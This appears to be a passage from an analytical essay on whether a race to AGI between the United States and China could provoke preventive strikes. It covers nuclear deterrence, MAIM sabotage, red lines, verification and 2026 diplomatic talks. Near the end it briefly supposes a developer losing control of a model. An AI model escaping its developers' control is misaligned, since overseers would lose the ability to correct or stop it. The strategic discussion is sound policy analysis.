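Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945 this was impossible, so security depended on having soldiers, tanks and an economy to supply them. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a huge American lead in wealth and weapons cannot overcome North Korea's deterrent, Fearon sees no reason why a still larger lead built on AGI would.

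The state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape the threat of retaliation. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose the enemy has 100 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city.

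Fearon mainly argues that the attacker could not know such odds with any confidence. The operation would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could make it harder with cheap decoys. Cyberattacks would not remove the problem, because they would probably disable an enemy's command system only temporarily and would leave the weapons in place.

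He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, because the attacker can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or use weapons that aren't delivered by missile. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that this underrates an intelligence far beyond our own, which might find methods that neither side has imagined. Fearon admits that he has no reply to some possibilities, such as an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks planning becomes pointless once we assume that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI projects, including one's own, by force if necessary, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. That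 would be an argument for something like Yudkowsky's ban, but it gives a state no reason to attack its rival's project while continuing its own.

He also stresses the time between an idea and its use. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories to produce it, and then an army that has learned to use it. A rival would have some of that time to respond, which makes the shift in power more gradual and, by Powell's reasoning, easier to bargain over.

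The argument is strong against the fear of sudden conquest, but it applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, and it does not rule out smaller losses. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that a nuclear opponent considered less than vital, and he mentions that better targeting might help China attack Taiwan. AGI could also weaken a rival's second strike until the rival adapted its forces. It could also bring the worse peacetime terms that his 1995 theory treats as a motive for war, but these would be much less bad than domination, and a state would be foolish to risk nuclear war to avoid them.

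### What leaders believe

Leaders who disagree with Fearon may attack anyway. In another chapter of the collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the real effects of AGI matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect those effects to be. A simple inequality shows how much depends on this. Let b be the probability, in a leader's mind, that a rival's AGI would bring domination, and L the harm that domination would do. A strike has a probability s of preventing it, and a probability e of starting a nuclear war that would do harm W. If we ignore the other costs, striking looks worthwhile when

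b × s × L > e × W.

Two leaders with the same intelligence reports and weapons may disagree about a strike because they disagree about how likely AGI is to bring domination. Both might think that domination would be as bad as nuclear war, so that L and W are equal, and that a strike has an even chance of working. If one is certain that AGI brings domination, a strike looks worthwhile to that leader as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 50%. If the other agrees with Fearon and puts the chance of domination at 10%, that leader would accept a risk of only 5%.

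*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants discussed an imagined AGI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which supports Mueller's claim that beliefs about AGI affect the choice. The exercises are weak evidence about how aggressive real leaders would be, because participants do not bear the consequences of what they recommend.

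Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask which conditions would make such an attack more likely. They consider states that want to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves and states that want to deny them to a rival. A state that already had AGI might therefore attack to stop others from catching up, much as Russell had wanted America to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI".

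The newsletter also described a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Convincing officials that powerful AI is important may make them more willing to attack, but officials who do not understand it will be unprepared for it. Public statements carry a similar risk. An American president who justifies a race by saying that the winner will dominate the world is also telling Chinese leaders what they would lose if the United States won.

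Uncertainty about a rival's progress could make an attack more likely. In the opening paper of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps says the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. But Brundage thinks speed is dangerous, partly because it leads developers to neglect security.

Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s, and that countries would then need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. But Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI could do most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers. Fearon's argument does not depend on the date, but he grants that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they raise the risk of a panicked response. A leader who believes Brundage's forecast has perhaps a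 year to find out whether a rival is close, and little time to negotiate.

### Which state is declining?

If AGI brings the shift in power that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, the declining state is the one that expects to get AGI second. At the end of 2026, that appears to be China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced American models are some months ahead of China's. American companies also have better access to advanced chips, so China would struggle to win a race that depended mainly on compute.

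A Chinese attack would then be the rare case of a weaker state striking a stronger rival whose lead is still growing, as Japan did in 1941. But China is weaker mostly in AI. Its nuclear forces could discourage the United States from answering a limited strike with a full-scale war, and China would not have to win a war to delay an American project. Some forms of sabotage would also have few downsides for China. Mueller notes that even a small chance of success can make such an attack worth trying.

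Still, Chinese leaders may not see themselves in this position. Mueller suggests that they might prefer China to be a "fast follower" that lets American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copies or steals the results and puts them to better use. An attack would destroy the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

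*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some support to this view. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. A government that expects to gain from AI mainly through factories and services has less reason to see an American lead as a threat to its survival. States with weaker AI programmes may have more reason to fight. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

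Press coverage of the CNAS report focused mostly on the reverse case, an American attack on China. The United States leads today, but the report's author, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Obama, thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. In his summary, he recommends that officials simulate a crisis to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. He does not mention military strikes in the summary.

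Stokes's report discusses what a "laggard state", one whose rival is ahead in AGI, might do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), whose headline called the idea "utterly reckless", Stokes also listed military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China had AGI.

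At an online event on 3 September 2026, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He did not call for an immediate attack, but a government that has already decided what evidence would justify a strike may find it easier to order one.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack them over what China might or might not do with them in future. His objection applies to any preventive attack, but an attack on an AGI project would rely on an unusually uncertain forecast, because American leaders would have to judge both how close China was to AGI and what AGI would allow it to do. 华侨网 acknowledged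 that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes would itself poison relations and that technological competition was no reason to declare war.

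## Would attacks, or the threat of them, stop a dangerous AI race?

A state can act against a rival's project in time only if it knows roughly how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China would often misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are imperfect measures of progress. A country that stockpiles chips may only be expanding its cloud services, and a better algorithm can make up for missing hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them.

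Governments have reason to hide their progress, since a project that appears to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring can itself raise tensions.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these errors matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is running a forbidden project. The watching state's intelligence services notice 90% of such projects and raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Real projects would then set off an alarm in 4.5% of years and false alarms would occur in 9.5%, so only about one alarm in three would be real. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

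False alarms also weaken the threat, because a rival that holds back may be attacked anyway. In this example, a rival that races faces a 90% risk of attack and one that holds back faces 10%, so holding back lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. If intelligence services caught only half of the real projects and raised false alarms in 30% of the years without one, holding back would lower the risk by 20 points.

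Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that dropping MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe. But a government that has promised to attack on evidence of a rival's progress needs better evidence than one that intends to wait. Their reply holds only if states would attack even without MAIM, which their critics doubt.

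### Where to draw the line

Even with good intelligence, the two sides need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, when AI research becomes fully automated. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this is about as late as a state could react. A fast recursion could be over before a rival had identified it and decided what to do.

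The line is also unclear. AI systems take over research gradually, and a developer can approach full automation in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. A developer can also get closer to a recursion without aiming for one, because a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge from outside how close a developer is to the line. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve considerably after the main training run.

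Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

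The example shows that a vague threat can work, but a blackout is a sudden event that everyone would recognise as harmful. Companies automate their research gradually and for commercial reasons, so a government might not know it had crossed a rival's line until the rival reacted.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and think inspections could help enforce them. MAIM's supporters want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI points out that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could only detect with inspections already in place. It could threaten something else that the rival values, but that would be a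 much broader kind of coercion.

### How long the damage would last

Iran's wartime drone attack on Amazon's data centres showed how exposed these buildings are, but stopping a country's whole AI effort is much harder. A published simulation of attacks on American and Chinese compute suggests that such attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

The simulation starts from forecasts of how much compute each country will have and how fast AI software will improve. It removes part of one country's compute and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence. A single attack on existing data centres causes little delay even if it destroys 90% of the compute in use, because each year's new chips add more than the last year's did. Attacks work best early, before most of the compute has been built, but that is when leaders have the least evidence that they need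 to attack. None of the simulated attacks made in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

The defender can also pool its surviving compute. In the simulation, the government gives nine-tenths of the remaining compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a fairly large attack. After a smaller attack, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had without one.

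These results depend on the defender continuing to race and paying to rebuild. Private investors and insurers might refuse to finance data centres that a foreign power had just bombed, and if the government did not replace their money, the delay would be longer. The simulation also covers only the destruction of compute, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of sabotage. A MIRI essay offers weak evidence on those from war games, in which American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but the essay's author had not yet seen a game in which it stopped them.

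Whether a delay is worth having depends on what it costs. Suppose a state gets 0.6 a year from its dispute with a rival and expects only 0.1 a year once the rival has AGI, starting next year. Each year of delay then saves it 0.5. With δ = 0.9, as in the bargaining model, a delay of n years is worth

0.5 × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

| Delay | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 |
| 3 years | 1.22 |
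| 5 years | 1.84 |
| 6 years | 2.11 |
| Permanent | 4.5 |

If the state loses 2 by attacking, permanent prevention is well worth it, but a delay of three or even five years is not. Attacking again every three years would not help, because the state would lose 2 each time to gain 1.22.

A short delay can still be worthwhile if the attacker uses it to solve the underlying problem. Suppose that, with probability r, the two states reach a lasting agreement during the three years that keeps the attacker's share at 0.6. The attack is then worth 1.22 + 3.28r, which exceeds 2 when r is above about 24%. Leaders who think an attack would shock both sides into negotiating may therefore consider it worthwhile. But an attack might also convince the rival that it needs superintelligence to be safe, which could make r lower than if nobody had attacked.

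### Deterring a determined rival

The best outcome for MAIM is that the threat works and nobody has to attack. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would work. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

Let V be what the rival gains if it reaches superintelligence, and K what it loses if it tries and the sabotage succeeds, both compared with stopping voluntarily. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing pays when

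(1 − s) × V > s × K.

If V is 100 and K is only 5, the rival should race unless sabotage has more than about a 95% chance of success. V increases as superintelligence seems more decisive, so sabotage has to be more reliable to deter the rival. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive therefore gives a state its reason to attack and also makes its rival harder to deter.

A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by raising K. If it threatened other damage that brought K up to 100, a 50% chance of success would be enough. But that is deterrence by punishment, which MIRI warns would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation than threats aimed only at the AI project. The calculation also assumes that the rival simply weighs gains against losses. Cautious leaders might give up at much lower odds of sabotage because they would hate to lose a huge investment. Frightened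 leaders might race whatever the odds.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A rival that expects sabotage must spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research. If other states threaten the riskiest methods most severely, the rival also has a reason to choose safer ones. These benefits are plausible but more modest than preventing any state from dominating the others.

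### Retaliation

The attacked state might hit back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American project, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might treat their threats as a bluff because it knows this.

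Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the essay that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. That means the saboteur needs no second strike, but it does not explain why the victim would refrain from using its own. Their point about the power grid also weakens their argument, because if vague nuclear threats have protected the grid from cyberattack, similar threats might protect American data centres.

They rely mainly on gradual escalation, which lowers the risk that the first move starts a war. But the victim also learns from minor sabotage where its defences are weak, so its project may be better protected by the time of the later, more dangerous steps.

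Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a state that attacked before then would find it harder to keep its allies and to persuade the victim that its aims were limited.

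Because China is behind, it might have more reason to attack than the United States but less ability to do so. The United States has far more compute, spread across more sites, and China's armed forces are less able to strike across an ocean. If the United States retaliated against China's much smaller stock of chips, China could end up further behind than before.

Even if the victim did not retaliate, it would probably change how it developed AI. It could move its best projects into fortified sites under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the next attack. Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the bombing of its Osirak reactor is a partial precedent. An attacker that feared domination would then face a more hostile rival, and one that feared an accident would have pushed the work out of the view of outside safety researchers.

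### What could weaken the motive

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that an unmanaged race could lead to preventive war, and they propose MAIM's rules on warnings, talks and inspections to reduce that risk. The original proposal also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

Clear rules should reduce accidental provocations. The benefit of putting data centres in remote places is more doubtful. It would save lives if an attack came, and the victim might be less inclined to retaliate. But for the same reasons, leaders who would never bomb a data centre in a suburb might consider bombing a remote one.

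Mueller, the RAND political scientist, considers how a state might avoid an attack on its AGI project. It can protect the project, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals, but these approaches conflict. Fortified and secret sites are harder to hit, but they make rivals more suspicious, and a rival that sees the fortifications going up may attack before they are finished. A state can discourage an attack by threatening punishment, but this does little to persuade a frightened rival that it will use AGI kindly. Reassurance requires openness, which makes secrets easier to steal and sites easier to find.

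Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit itself to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would keep open the possibility of an outright American victory, and that possibility would alarm China.

Inspection is the most promising form of reassurance because it directly addresses the commitment problem. It can reveal a violation while the other side can still respond, which reduces the gain from cheating. However, it cannot hold a state to its promises once that state is strong enough to ignore them.

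The threat of attack can enforce an agreement only if governments have time to detect a violation, decide and act before the violator gains a decisive lead. If recursive self-improvement took six months to produce that lead, inspectors came every month and a government needed two months to respond, there would be at least three months to spare. If it took three weeks, monthly inspections would be too slow, and the agreement would need an earlier limit, such as a cap on compute. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find a new algorithm, so any cap might have to fall as software improved.

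Hendrycks and Khoja call early work on verifying where chips are and on AI-assisted inspections of data centres promising. But they think states will not accept such intrusion until the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. Russell had hoped that a threat would get the Soviet Union to agree to atomic inspections, and nobody learned whether it would have. A threat may persuade a rival to negotiate, but it also gives the rival a reason to hide whatever it would need if the talks failed.

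### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but Trump uses that term for AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to report through the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

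Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, also describes Trump as reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

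Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what either country may build. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

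The incident channel could still prevent a war caused by a mistake. A government that saw alarming activity in a rival's data centres could ask about it before acting, and a developer that had lost control of a model could warn the other side. But a state with a forbidden project would give the same reassuring answer as a state without one, and neither government has announced inspections that would let the other tell the difference.
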